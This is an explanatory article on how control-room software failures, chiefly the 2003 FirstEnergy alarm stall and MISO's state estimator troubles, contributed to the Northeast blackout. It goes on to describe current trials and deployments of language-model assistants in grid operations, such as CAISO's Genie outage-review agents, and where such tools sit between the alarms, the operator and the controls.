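# Lessons from energy management software failures for AI in grid control

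## Control-room software and the people who rely on it

An energy management system (EMS) is the set of programs that control-room staff use to monitor, analyse and control an electricity transmission grid. Operators see almost nothing of the grid directly, so they rely on their screens to know its condition. The software has sometimes failed. In the best-known case, on 14 August 2003, an Ohio utility lost its alarms without knowing it about two hours before a blackout hit an area of some 50 million people. Utilities are now bringing assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into control rooms. Whether the old failures can recur in the new software depends a good deal on where each program sits between the equipment and the person responsible for it.

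Grids need this software because electricity is hard to store and to direct. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the main public investigation of the blackout, explains both constraints. Generators have to produce electricity at the instant customers use it, because nobody can store it economically in large quantities. Operators cannot direct it with a valve, as they could water, because power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) of each. When a line goes out of service, its share of the power moves immediately to the remaining lines, even if they lack the capacity to carry it.

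### From the substation to the screen

The circuit breakers at each end of a high-voltage line are large switches. A small computer in the substation, called a remote terminal unit, records whether the breaker is open or closed and how much power is flowing. A master station collects these readings over telephone lines, microwave links or other channels. The remote units, the links and the master station make up the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the part of the EMS that gathers measurements and sends switching commands. In 2003 a collection cycle took from a few seconds to several minutes. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives 4 to 10 seconds as the usual interval for real-time data. Control centres also pass readings to their neighbours, so several control rooms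 may show the state of the same line.

The alarm processor checks each new reading and signals the important ones with sounds, flashing symbols or changes of colour. A status alarm indicates that a device has changed state or is in the wrong one, such as a breaker that was closed at the last scan and is now open. A limit alarm indicates that a measured quantity has gone above or below a preset value, such as when a line is carrying more power than it safely can. The Task Force compared the two with the warnings in a car, where one light shows that the parking brake is on and another that the engine is too hot.

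Operators depend on alarms because nobody can watch every reading. Choi and colleagues estimate that the Texas grid operator's control room gets about 1,000 alarms on an average day, and that the number can pass 100,000 in an emergency such as the winter storm of February 2021. The rate then rises from one alarm every minute and a half to more than one every second, which is the main reason people want software that sorts alarms.

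The same readings also feed the state estimator, a program that fits a model of the network to imperfect measurements. Raw data often conflict. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a meter shows 58 megawatts flowing along a line whose breakers are both marked open. Open breakers would stop the flow, so either the breaker status is out of date or the meter is wrong. The state estimator compares such readings with everything else known about the network and calculates the voltages and flows that fit best, including at places with no meter. In 2003 the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the grid in much of the Midwest, usually ran its estimator every five minutes. Modern control rooms typically get a result within 60 seconds, and the program reaches a solution in about 99.9% of cases.

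Contingency analysis starts from that result. It removes one line or generator at a time from the model, recalculates the flows, and lists whatever would overload or fail. MISO ran this program less often than its estimator, and many utilities in 2003 did not run it in real time at all. A change on a line therefore appears on the screen within seconds, but calculating its effect on the rest of the grid takes longer.

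The operator sees all of this on large wall displays and on desk monitors, of which Choi and colleagues counted an average of eight per operator. The operator works out whether a reading is normal, why it has changed and what will happen if it stays that way, then finds the relevant procedure, issues an instruction and checks the effect. Some instructions go by telephone to power plants. Others go from the EMS back through SCADA to the remote unit, which opens or closes the breaker. One EMS program, automatic generation control, already acts without an operator's instruction, continually adjusting the output of power plants to keep supply and demand in balance.

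### One failure ahead

Besides responding to failures, operators run the grid so that it can lose any single major element without breaching its operating limits. Engineers call such a grid N-1 secure, where N is the number of elements.

Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 500. The system is N-1 secure, because if one line fails, the other two will carry 450 each, which is within their limits. After that failure, the system is no longer N-1 secure, because if a second line fails, the third will have to carry all 900 megawatts and will disconnect or suffer damage. The operators have to act before a second failure, for example by raising the output of power plants inside the city until the lines bring in no more than 500 megawatts.

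Meanwhile, the display shows a status alarm for the loss of the first line but no limit alarm, because neither of the remaining lines is overloaded. The contingency analysis program checks what would happen if another fault occurred. Without it, an operator who misses the status alarm can see only acceptable numbers while the grid is one fault away from serious trouble.

In 2003, North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) operating policy required operators to return the system to N-1 security as soon as practical, and within 30 minutes at most. If the analysis runs every five minutes, six missed runs take up the full 30 minutes. Operators hold a few parts of the grid to a stricter standard and prepare for the loss of two elements at once, for instance around a dense city or where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

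### Who watches, who directs and who repairs

In 2003, the operators of about 140 "control areas" in North America had the main responsibility for grid reliability. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose alarms failed, ran one of these areas. Its operators had to balance supply and demand, keep their area N-1 secure, warn their neighbours of trouble and, as a last resort, cut off some customers to save the rest. NERC (now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation) has since divided these duties between two roles, though one company may fill both. A transmission operator looks after lines and voltages, and a balancing authority matches generation to demand.

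A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across several utilities and can direct their operators. There were 18 in 2003, and FirstEnergy's coordinator, MISO, covered 37 control areas. A coordinator can notice problems that cross a boundary or that a utility has missed, but it is only a partly independent check because much of its information comes from the utilities' own systems. Coordinators' powers also varied, and the Task Force noted that MISO had less authority over its members than PJM, a neighbouring coordinator, had over its own.

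IT staff keep the EMS running by maintaining the servers, installing updates and restarting programs that have stopped. At FirstEnergy, one server backed up the others, and the programs on a failed server moved to it automatically, a process known as failover. The failure also automatically paged the IT staff but not the operators. Operators and IT staff needed to hear from each other because one group knew the grid and the other knew the computers. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline, lists IT and EMS support among the functions that affect what operators know. It also recommends that operators themselves monitor the status of tools such as alarm management and contingency analysis. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) lists the same task alongside monitoring frequency, voltage and power flows.

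### Language models, retrieval, tool calls and agents

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and computer code, from which it picks up patterns of language, a great deal of factual knowledge and some ability to work through problems. A state estimator, one of the older EMS programs, solves equations that engineers wrote for that purpose, but nobody has written down the rules by which a language model arrives at a particular answer. Unlike the older programs, a language model may also give different answers to the same question. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, notes that engineers usually build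 in some randomness deliberately.

A language model's training ends months or more before an operator uses it, so it cannot cover the current state of the grid, such as whether a breaker is open. Developers get around this with retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents or data and adds them to the model's input. The system in *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026) does something similar for a local distribution network with batteries. An operator asks a question in ordinary English, the model turns it into a database query, and the software checks the query and runs it on stored measurements. The query is read-only, so it cannot alter the data. But if the model writes the wrong query, the operator gets real measurements that answer a different question.

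A tool call goes further. The model writes a request for another program, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result. Choi and colleagues describe a design in which an operator asks for a study of how the grid would behave after a disturbance. The model writes a short program that collects the files and starts the established analysis tool. The engineering calculation is unchanged, but a language model now chooses the inputs and describes the outcome, and a mistake in either step can make the reported answer wrong even when the calculation is sound.

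An agent is software that uses a model to choose a series of actions and carry them out with little or no human direction in between. If a study shows outages spreading, for example, the model can write code for a second study of how to change generation, or possibly code to carry out a switching operation. An agent that only runs studies can waste an operator's time or mislead them, but one with access to switching can disconnect a line.

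### Three places for an assistant

A control-room assistant is software built on a language model that summarises information, answers questions, analyses data or makes recommendations for grid operators. It can sit at three points on the path from the substation to the operator's screen and back. Suppose a breaker on a line opens and the assistant makes a mistake about it.

The operator may keep the usual alarms and displays and consult the assistant only when they choose to. If the assistant relies on old data and wrongly answers that a line is in service, the operator can catch the error because the status alarm has sounded and the display shows an open breaker. The operator is also likely to notice if the assistant stops working altogether, because their questions will get no reply. The failures to worry about in this arrangement are plausible wrong answers, especially to questions the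 operator cannot quickly check.

An AI assistant may instead sit between the alarms and the operator, grouping or summarising alarms before anyone sees them. Choi and colleagues propose using generative AI to connect floods of alarms with possible actions, and also a display that selects what to show according to the situation. This would clearly help when alarms arrive every second. But if the summary leaves out an open breaker, the operator may have no reason to look for it. A complete breakdown could be just as hard to spot, because an operator who has stopped receiving alarms sees much the same screen as when there are none. Both failures therefore matter far more here than they do for an assistant that works alongside the operator.

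The third position is between the operator and the controls, where the assistant drafts switching instructions, prepares changes to generation or sends commands itself. If it works from a model in which the line is still in service, it may recommend a step that overloads another line. The operator could have an accurate picture of the grid and still approve the step, or might have no chance to stop it. The important questions are whether the action is right, whether somebody checks it in time, and whether anyone can undo it. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and its guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance also describes them as typically used in business networks, on data exported from the control systems. An assistant in either of the last two positions is therefore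 much closer to the equipment than the agencies regarded as normal in late 2025.

Whether an assistant sits beside the operator or between the operator and the alarms depends on habit as well as on wiring. An operator may have the full alarm list on one monitor and an assistant's summary of it on another, and stop reading the list after some months of good summaries. A diagram of the installation would still show the assistant as an optional extra, but in practice the operator now relies on it to learn about alarms. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it.

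## The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy's operators relied mostly on alarms to notice changes on the grid. Many control rooms also have a map board, a wall display of every major line and power plant in the area, but theirs did not. On 14 August 2003 the alarm processor stopped working at about 14:14, and the first evidence that anyone in the control room knew this is from 15:42. By then the company had lost three of the main lines supplying Cleveland and Akron. The blackout began to spread across the region at 16:06.

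MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, had unrelated trouble with its own software the same afternoon. The table lists both failures alongside events on the grid, with times (Eastern Daylight Time) from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | FirstEnergy's control software | The grid | MISO's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | | State estimator gives a result with too large an error |
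| 13:00–13:07 | | | Analyst gets good results by hand but leaves automatic runs off |
| 13:31 | | Eastlake 5 generating unit shuts down | |
| 14:02 | | Stuart–Atlanta line trips in southern Ohio | |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line trips and recloses | |
| 14:41 | Primary server fails; its programs move to the backup | | |
| 14:44 | | | Automatic runs resume; estimator fails again |
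| 14:54 | Backup server fails | | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | |
| 15:08 | Warm reboot restores the server but not the alarms | | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line trips | |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton trips and stays out | Contingency analysis works when run by hand |
| 15:42 | Operator tells IT staff about the alarms | | |
| 16:04 | | | Automatic analysis works again |
| 16:06 | | Sammis–Star line trips; the cascade begins | |

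A line trips when protective equipment detects a fault and opens the breakers. Many faults clear by themselves, so the breakers usually close again after a moment, which engineers call reclosing. If the fault is still there, they open again and stay open.

### From a secure grid to a cascade

The day was hot but not unusually so, and air conditioners were using a lot of reactive power. Reactive power is the part of an alternating-current supply that does no useful work but keeps the voltage up. It travels poorly over long distances, so power plants near the customers have to provide it. Between 13:13 and 13:28 a FirstEnergy operator phoned one plant after another to ask for more. One of them was Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt unit on Lake Erie, which shut down at 13:31 while its operator was trying to supply more reactive power. FirstEnergy then had to import more power, and by 15:00 imports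 covered 21% of its demand of about 12,080 megawatts.

After the loss of Eastlake 5, nobody at FirstEnergy checked whether the grid could withstand another failure. The company had a contingency analysis program, but its automatic runs had caused problems since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had a question. The Task Force found that the program was probably running that afternoon but that no one consulted it.

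The grid was still N-1 secure at this point. For NERC's separate technical investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), engineers modeled the grid's condition at 15:05 and checked the model against measurements at more than 1,500 places. They then simulated more than 800 possible failures, and none overloaded a line or pushed a voltage outside its limits.

At 15:05:41, FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. It was a 345-kilovolt line, the highest voltage on FirstEnergy's routes into Cleveland. The trip left the grid without a margin, so losing either the Hanna–Juniper line or the Perry nuclear plant would have pushed other lines beyond their emergency limits. According to the Task Force's simulations, the grid could have lost Harding–Chamberlin without this danger if Eastlake 5 had been running.

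NERC policy gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. After 26 minutes, the Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree while loaded to 88% of its rating. Its power moved to the remaining lines, and the load on Star–South Canton rose from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%, which was still within its emergency rating. Star–South Canton had touched a tree at 14:27 and recovered, but it touched one again at 15:41 and stayed out of service.

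Power for Cleveland and Akron now flowed through the lower-voltage 138-kilovolt network, which was not designed to carry so much. Sixteen of its lines failed between 15:39 and 16:09, and parts of Akron went dark. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line also tripped, though it had not touched a tree. It was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that its protective relay reacted as if to a distant short circuit. This cut the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east. Lines and generators across the region then disconnected themselves too fast for anyone to intervene, and by 16:13 more than 500 generating units had stopped.

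### A program stuck in a loop

FirstEnergy's EMS was GE's XA/21, in service since 1995. Several of its processes (programs running at the same time) shared a data structure, an organised block of memory. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* that a coding error let two processes write to it at once. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which the processes act.

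A simplified example, which is not GE's actual code, shows how such a collision can create an endless loop. Suppose alarms are stored in a list, and each entry gives the position of the next. Two processes are each adding an alarm, and both find that slot 7 is free. The first puts its alarm there, making slot 7 the end of the list. The second overwrites that alarm with its own and then, as usual, links the last entry to the new one. Both entries are now slot 7, so slot 7 points to itself, and a program reading the list will keep returning to it. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished.

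At FirstEnergy, the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop while it was processing an alarm. New readings piled up in its input buffers, the memory that holds data waiting to be processed, until the buffers overflowed. The operators heard no alarms and saw none on their screens, and none went to the printed log. FirstEnergy believed that data had also backed up on the way to its remote terminals in substations. Several of those terminals stopped between 14:20 and 14:25.

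The primary server failed at 14:41 because of the stalled program, the queue of data for the terminals, or both. Failover then moved everything to the backup. Failover works well when a computer breaks down and its programs can run normally on another one, but here the fault was in the program itself. The program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

The IT staff responded to the automatic pages and started work on the servers, but the Task Force found no sign that they told the operators. At 15:08 they completed a warm reboot, which restarts one computer while the rest of the system keeps running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff believed they had fixed the problem because the start-up diagnostics showed all the expected processes running. A program caught in a loop still counts as running. The staff did not check with the control room, where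 asking about recent alarms might have exposed the failure.

The IT staff learned of the alarm failure only when an operator contacted them at 15:42. A second attempt at a warm reboot took both servers down again between 15:46 and 15:59. The IT staff and operators discussed a cold reboot, which shuts down and restarts the whole system, but the operators thought the grid was too precarious to lose the rest of their software, even temporarily. Late that day, GE and FirstEnergy concluded that only a cold reboot would work. The IT staff did one early on 15 August, and the alarms came back.

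Most of the EMS kept working throughout, collecting accurate readings and letting operators send commands to the breakers. GE Energy (2004) rejected claims that its software had caused the blackout, noting that operators still had access to accurate information. They did have access, but the information was scattered across many displays, which an operator would have had to check repeatedly by hand. Operators had no reason to do so while the alarms seemed to be working. NERC concluded that losing the alarm processor would have been only a partial handicap if the operators had known about it.

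This was a silent failure, meaning that the system lost a function without giving its users any sign. A separate alarm could have reported the failure, but FirstEnergy's EMS had none. The IT staff were paged only about the terminals and servers, which failed after the alarm program. As NERC pointed out, even perfect communication between the operators and the IT staff would therefore have left 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54, in which neither group knew about the alarm failure.

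### Eight weeks to find the bug

The Blaster computer worm had started spreading three days before the blackout, and GE did not immediately rule it out as the cause, although the XA/21 did not run on Windows. About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants on the roughly one million lines of code in the alarm program. To reproduce the failure in a Florida laboratory, they had to slow the system by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms, which widened a gap that normally lasted only milliseconds. The team identified the race condition about eight weeks after the blackout. The Task Force found no evidence that a malicious attack played a part.

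Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours at GE's customers without the bug appearing, and doubted that more testing would have found it. But the bug needed an unusual combination of alarms as well as unlucky timing, so a clean record from mostly ordinary days was weak evidence of how the program would behave on a bad one. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed several times before, though never in this way, and one said that such failures were not unusual.

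Others disagreed about how avoidable the bug was. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute thought some faults would always escape testing in code this complex. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on designing robust software. He compared the case to the 1990 collapse of AT&T's telephone network, which also began with a small software flaw.

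Neumann's complaint was about design, so it can be right even if Unum was right about testing. FirstEnergy could have detected the stall without finding the bug that caused it, by running a small independent program that checked every minute whether the alarm processor was still finishing its work.

GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities in the autumn of 2003. FirstEnergy had made its last major update to the system in 1998 and had decided well before the blackout to replace it. According to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, FirstEnergy applied GE's fixes and brought forward its move to another supplier's system.

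### The state estimator at MISO

MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, because it received accurate readings from FirstEnergy all afternoon, including breaker positions. But MISO's own tools were still under development and could not make full use of the data.

The trouble started at 12:12, when the 230-kilovolt Bloomington–Denois Creek line, in another utility's area, failed. MISO had not yet linked the line's status to its state estimator, so the model still treated the line as in service. The measured flows no longer matched the model, and at 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error. An analyst switched off the trigger for the estimator's automatic runs, a normal step when looking for such a problem. He corrected the line's status and got a good result at 13:00 and a working contingency analysis at 13:07, but he forgot to switch the trigger back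 on before going to lunch.

A colleague noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not producing results. The analyst switched the trigger back on, but by then the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped, and MISO's model was not linked to that line's status either. The line was in an area that PJM, not MISO, oversaw. Its loss had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's power flows, but it stopped MISO's estimator from solving.

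At 15:08 the analyst correctly worked out which line was missing, marked it as out of service in the model and got a valid solution. He told the control room, but the operators checked their outage schedule and said the line was in service. He changed the model back, and the estimator failed again. At 15:29 he asked the operators to telephone PJM, and MISO then learned that the line had been out since 14:02. The estimator then worked, and a manual run of the contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, the same minute the Star–South Canton line went out for good. Automatic analysis was working again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

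The correct solution at 15:08 alone would not have revealed FirstEnergy's trouble, because it used data from about 15:04, just before Harding–Chamberlin tripped. But if the operators had accepted the analyst's correction, later runs might have detected the danger well before Hanna–Juniper failed. The Task Force also describes a MISO contingency analysis at about 15:00 that listed several hundred violations, some of them at FirstEnergy, which is hard to reconcile with a state estimator that was not solving. The Task Force found no indication that MISO acted on the specific danger created by losing Harding–Chamberlin.

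MISO had two other ways to notice the lost lines. Its alarms showed FirstEnergy's breakers opening, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the important breakers. MISO discovered the Harding–Chamberlin trip that evening while going through the breaker log.

MISO also had a program for monitoring flowgates, which are lines or groups of lines where the grid is short of capacity. The program got its outage information from a shared industry database that was not intended for real-time use. The utility that monitored Stuart–Atlanta, for example, had 24 hours to enter an outage. NERC calculated that, with current data, the program would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. MISO did not call FirstEnergy with this warning until 15:36, four minutes after Hanna–Juniper had tripped.

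### Clues in the control room and on the telephone

FirstEnergy's control room showed signs of computer trouble, but none pointed directly to the alarms. At 14:19 and 14:25 operators discussed failed remote terminals with callers. At 14:32 scheduling staff remarked that the totals were not updating after they entered changes. After both servers failed, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and operators often had to go through several screens to reach the one they wanted.

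The strip charts, on which pens recorded measurements on moving paper, were also misleading. When they failed, the pens stayed at the last valid reading and drew straight lines. One chart showed the load on the Star–South Canton transmission line. Somebody on a recorded telephone line spoke of "flatlining" at 15:01, but the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported that the charts had failed.

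The lack of alarms was itself a sign that the alarm system had failed. According to NERC, the alarm log would normally have printed scores of routine entries in an hour and a half, but on 14 August it printed none in that time. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, though investigators suspected that he added the entry later.

Meanwhile, outsiders were telephoning FirstEnergy with better information than its operators had. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called at 14:32 to ask about the line's brief trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had not seen the trip. They discussed the call with some concern at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. The lack of alarms led AEP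 to doubt its own correct evidence, and a minute later it decided to treat that evidence as a "fluke" and check other equipment.

More calls came in after the Hanna–Juniper line tripped. At about 15:35 a power plant and another FirstEnergy control centre reported electrical disturbances. The Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike, and its operator said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a problem, but thought it was on the local distribution network or somebody else's system. Perry called again at 15:42, and at 15:46 warned that the plant was close to shutting down.

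Some of the information was confusing. A tree-trimming crew that had seen a line hit a tree reported the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing normally on that one. When PJM called at 15:56 to say that Sammis–Star was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it, possibly because it used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of total electrical load) for the line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. Even then, FirstEnergy's staff thought AEP must have lost some major equipment.

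At 15:42 an operator finally put several clues together and told the IT staff that people were calling about line trips, that nothing was updating on the computers, and that "we've got something seriously sick". There is no indication that he told the other operators at that moment.

The Task Force considered this failure to share information the main reason the operators took so long to understand their situation. The person responsible for voltages worked across the hall from those responsible for lines. Operators kept separate handwritten logs, and FirstEnergy had no systematic way to brief incoming shifts. Each call could look like an isolated oddity to the person who answered it, especially when the screens showed nothing wrong.

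### Causes beyond the software

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups. First, FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had failed to understand how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was. Second, FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that conditions were deteriorating. Third, the company had let trees grow too tall beside its lines. Fourth, the reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM, did not give effective help. The second group includes the alarm failure, the poor communication between IT staff and operators, and the unused contingency analysis.

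Trees caused all three of the 345-kilovolt failures between 15:05 and 15:41. The lines were within their emergency ratings, so they should not have sagged into anything. FirstEnergy cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, and patrolled the lines from the air twice a year. From the air, it was hard to judge the distance between a tree and the wire above. At Hanna–Juniper, a crew was cutting trees three spans away when the line made contact. NERC judged that in calm weather, with properly cleared routes, the chance of these three lines failing at random within about half an hour would have been extremely small.

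FirstEnergy had also planned badly. It had not done rigorous long-term studies or tested what would happen if several things failed together, and its voltage limits were lower than most neighbours'. The Task Force counted this poor planning among the causes of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* called it a serious deficiency but not a cause, because NERC used "cause" only for conditions without which the blackout would not have happened. NERC's engineers found that the area was close to a voltage collapse, but that a different sequence of events had brought down the grid.

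The operators were poorly trained. They had learned mainly on the job, had never been through a major disturbance, and had no simulator training for emergencies. They and MISO's operators held NERC certificates, but the certificates covered basic operations and little about emergencies.

Both investigations held organisations and people responsible. NERC listed as causes the absence of any system to detect an alarm processor failure, the lack of a procedure for telling operators about one, the incomplete testing after the reboot, and the lack of another display from which operators could see the state of the grid. It explicitly refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. By this reasoning, a well-run control room could have coped with the race condition.

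### What timely action could have prevented

If the operators had learned of the alarm failure by 15:08, they could have found the Harding–Chamberlin outage on displays that still worked and warned their neighbours to watch FirstEnergy's grid more closely. NERC also suggested that they could have tried to restore the line later, after other lines had failed, but the Task Force doubted that this would have worked because the tree was still there.

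Cutting off some customers, a last resort known as load shedding, was the more promising step. The Task Force modelled a cut of 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. This would have lowered the load on the Star–South Canton line only from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and might not have saved the line, which was already touching a tree. But it would have prevented the later trip of the Sammis–Star line, which started the cascade.

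By the time the Sammis–Star line was about to fail, the necessary cut in demand had grown to 1,500 megawatts. In the Task Force's model, a cut of that size would have reduced the line's load from 120% of its rating to 101% and brought the voltage back above the minimum. NERC put the necessary cut at 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts. The lower figure is about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon and about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout affected.

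The last moment at which the operators could have prevented the blackout is less certain. The Task Force concluded that a cut of 1,500 megawatts at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted it, but also wrote that 15:46 may already have been too late. The amount needed was rising quickly as lines failed, and FirstEnergy could not cut off so many customers within minutes because it had no automatic scheme for doing so around Cleveland and few suitable breakers that operators could open remotely. Its emergency plans were mainly for energy shortages, in which staff would travel out to disconnect groups of customers in turn. When the operators began to understand what had happened, at 15:42, they had 24 minutes left before 16:06. If the IT staff had tested the alarms after the reboot at 15:08, the operators would have had almost an hour.

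## Language-model assistants in grid control rooms today

Every night, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's transmission grid, uses agents built on language models to review requests for planned outages. This is the clearest case of an assistant in regular use at a grid operator. The other five systems in the table are in trials, open for demonstration or still in research. None of the developers reports letting its system operate a breaker or a power plant without a person's approval.

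| System and developer | Latest reported status | Position | What it can do | Results its developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (OATI, with CAISO) | In production for outage reviews, 2026 | Between outage requests and reviewers, with a chatbot beside them | Advise | Processing and lookup times |
| GridCompanion (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST) | Trials in working grid environments, July 2026 | Beside the operator | Advise, with read-only access | None |
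| GridMind (Argonne National Laboratory) | Research prototype, 2025 | Beside the user, with no live data | Run studies and recommend | Success rates and speed on test grids |
| aLLarMa (EPRI) | Public demonstration, March 2026 | Beside the operator | Answer questions and suggest actions | None |
| eGridGPT (National Laboratory of the Rockies) | Research platform | Beside the operator | Simulate and recommend | One test of matching equipment names |
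| SEA-IT (National Laboratory of the Rockies) | Research dashboard, June 2026 | Between the alarms and the operator | Propose steps for approval | None |

The main accounts of these systems cite no independent evaluation. Their results come from the companies and laboratories that built them.

### Outage reviews in California

Owners of lines and power plants must ask permission before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. Reviewers then check whether the grid can do without it on the chosen day, given everything else that will be out. CAISO reviews these requests as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Planning for an outage can start 90 to 120 days ahead. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro,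 2026) reports that staff spend roughly 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), the company that built CAISO's assistant, Genie.

Genie divides the work among several agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the main ones as of mid-2025. One reads each request, including any free-text notes, looks for terms from CAISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Others search past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures, and another combines the findings into a nightly report. Khuhro also describes an agent that answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and one that monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. The models run in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's outage data.

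OATI most prominently reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or less than a second per request. In that time it checks the modelling and the market impact, compares each request with past outages and searches for keywords. Looking up a procedure or a substation diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. Khuhro attributes these results to a talk by Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO at a 2026 engineering conference, so they are CAISO's results as relayed by its supplier.

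The computers take eight minutes. Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 staff hours remain, although the purpose of the project was to save them. In July 2025, Enlit World quoted Khaled Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's chief information and technology officer, on the value of freeing operators for other important tasks. At about the same time, Latitude Media reported that CAISO had chosen review time as its first measure of success but was still working out how long a review took without Genie, the baseline needed to calculate the saving.

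Khuhro also does not say how many problems Genie missed or how many valid requests it flagged. Someone at the conference asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the model with older methods, validating it separately for each use and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. The advice is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers still carefully checking requests that Genie has not flagged.

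It is not clear when Genie went into regular use. In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have them in the outage system by December. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the programme entry for a February conference session, still described Genie as "being developed" with CAISO. By the time of Gopinathan's talk, it was in production.

Genie advises reviewers, who have the evidence in front of them and make the final decision. Most of its work concerns the next day's grid, which leaves hours to catch a mistake. But errors in outage records can still reach the control room, as they did at MISO in 2003. Genie's alerts about critical outages are also closer to real-time operation than its nightly reports, because an operator may have to act on them immediately.

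### Read-only trials in Germany

GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, is at an earlier stage. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *GridCompanion* (2025) announced the first practical tests in September 2025, in the institute's control-room laboratory. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that the first trials in working grid environments were under way by July 2026, including power flow studies and the analysis of complex grid data. The article names no grid operator and gives no measurements.

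The assistant gathers information from existing programs and helps staff analyse faults, evaluate data and write documentation. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST explains that the assistant gets its data through standard interfaces or from files that the control system exports. It cannot write anything back, so a model error cannot open a breaker directly, but a wrong answer could still lead an operator to open one. Exported files may also be out of date.

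GridCompanion runs on the grid operator's own computers, with models such as Mistral Small 4, so that no data leave the building. Fraunhofer also sells a staged programme in which a utility picks possible uses, tests them and judges their benefits before deciding whether to deploy them. *AI supported interaction in grid management*, from the grid control system supplier PSI, describes a narrower pilot that connects language models to PSI's browser for network data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call other programs. PSI calls this work early-stage and has not decided whether to extend it to other products.

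### One question, step by step

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that combines a language model with conventional engineering software. One agent schedules generation at the lowest cost within the grid's limits, and another runs contingency analysis. Both use pandapower, an open-source program that solves the power flow equations. The developers instruct the model to call a tool for every number and never to invent a solver's output. They tested the system on standard model grids that researchers share, with no connection to a control room.

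Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, call this kind of design "solver-grounded". The design adds a verification gate to a plain tool call. The gate is ordinary software that checks the result and the answer before the operator sees them. If a check fails, the system should try again or report that it has no valid answer.

The city with three identical lines makes a convenient test. Each line can safely carry 500 megawatts. Demand has risen, and the lines now bring in 1,050 megawatts instead of 900, or 350 each. The operator asks which single line loss would overload line C. The right answer is either A or B, because C would then carry 525 megawatts.

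The model first has to interpret the question. A term may have a local meaning. In Khuhro's example, "COI" is the California–Oregon Intertie, but a general-purpose chatbot might read it as "certificate of insurance". An operator would notice that mistake at once. Picking the wrong line is more dangerous, because the answer would look normal. It is also easy to do, since equipment names and numbers in a utility's live model usually differ from those in its planning model, as Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *eGridGPT*. "Overload" is ambiguous too, because a line has both a normal and an emergency rating.

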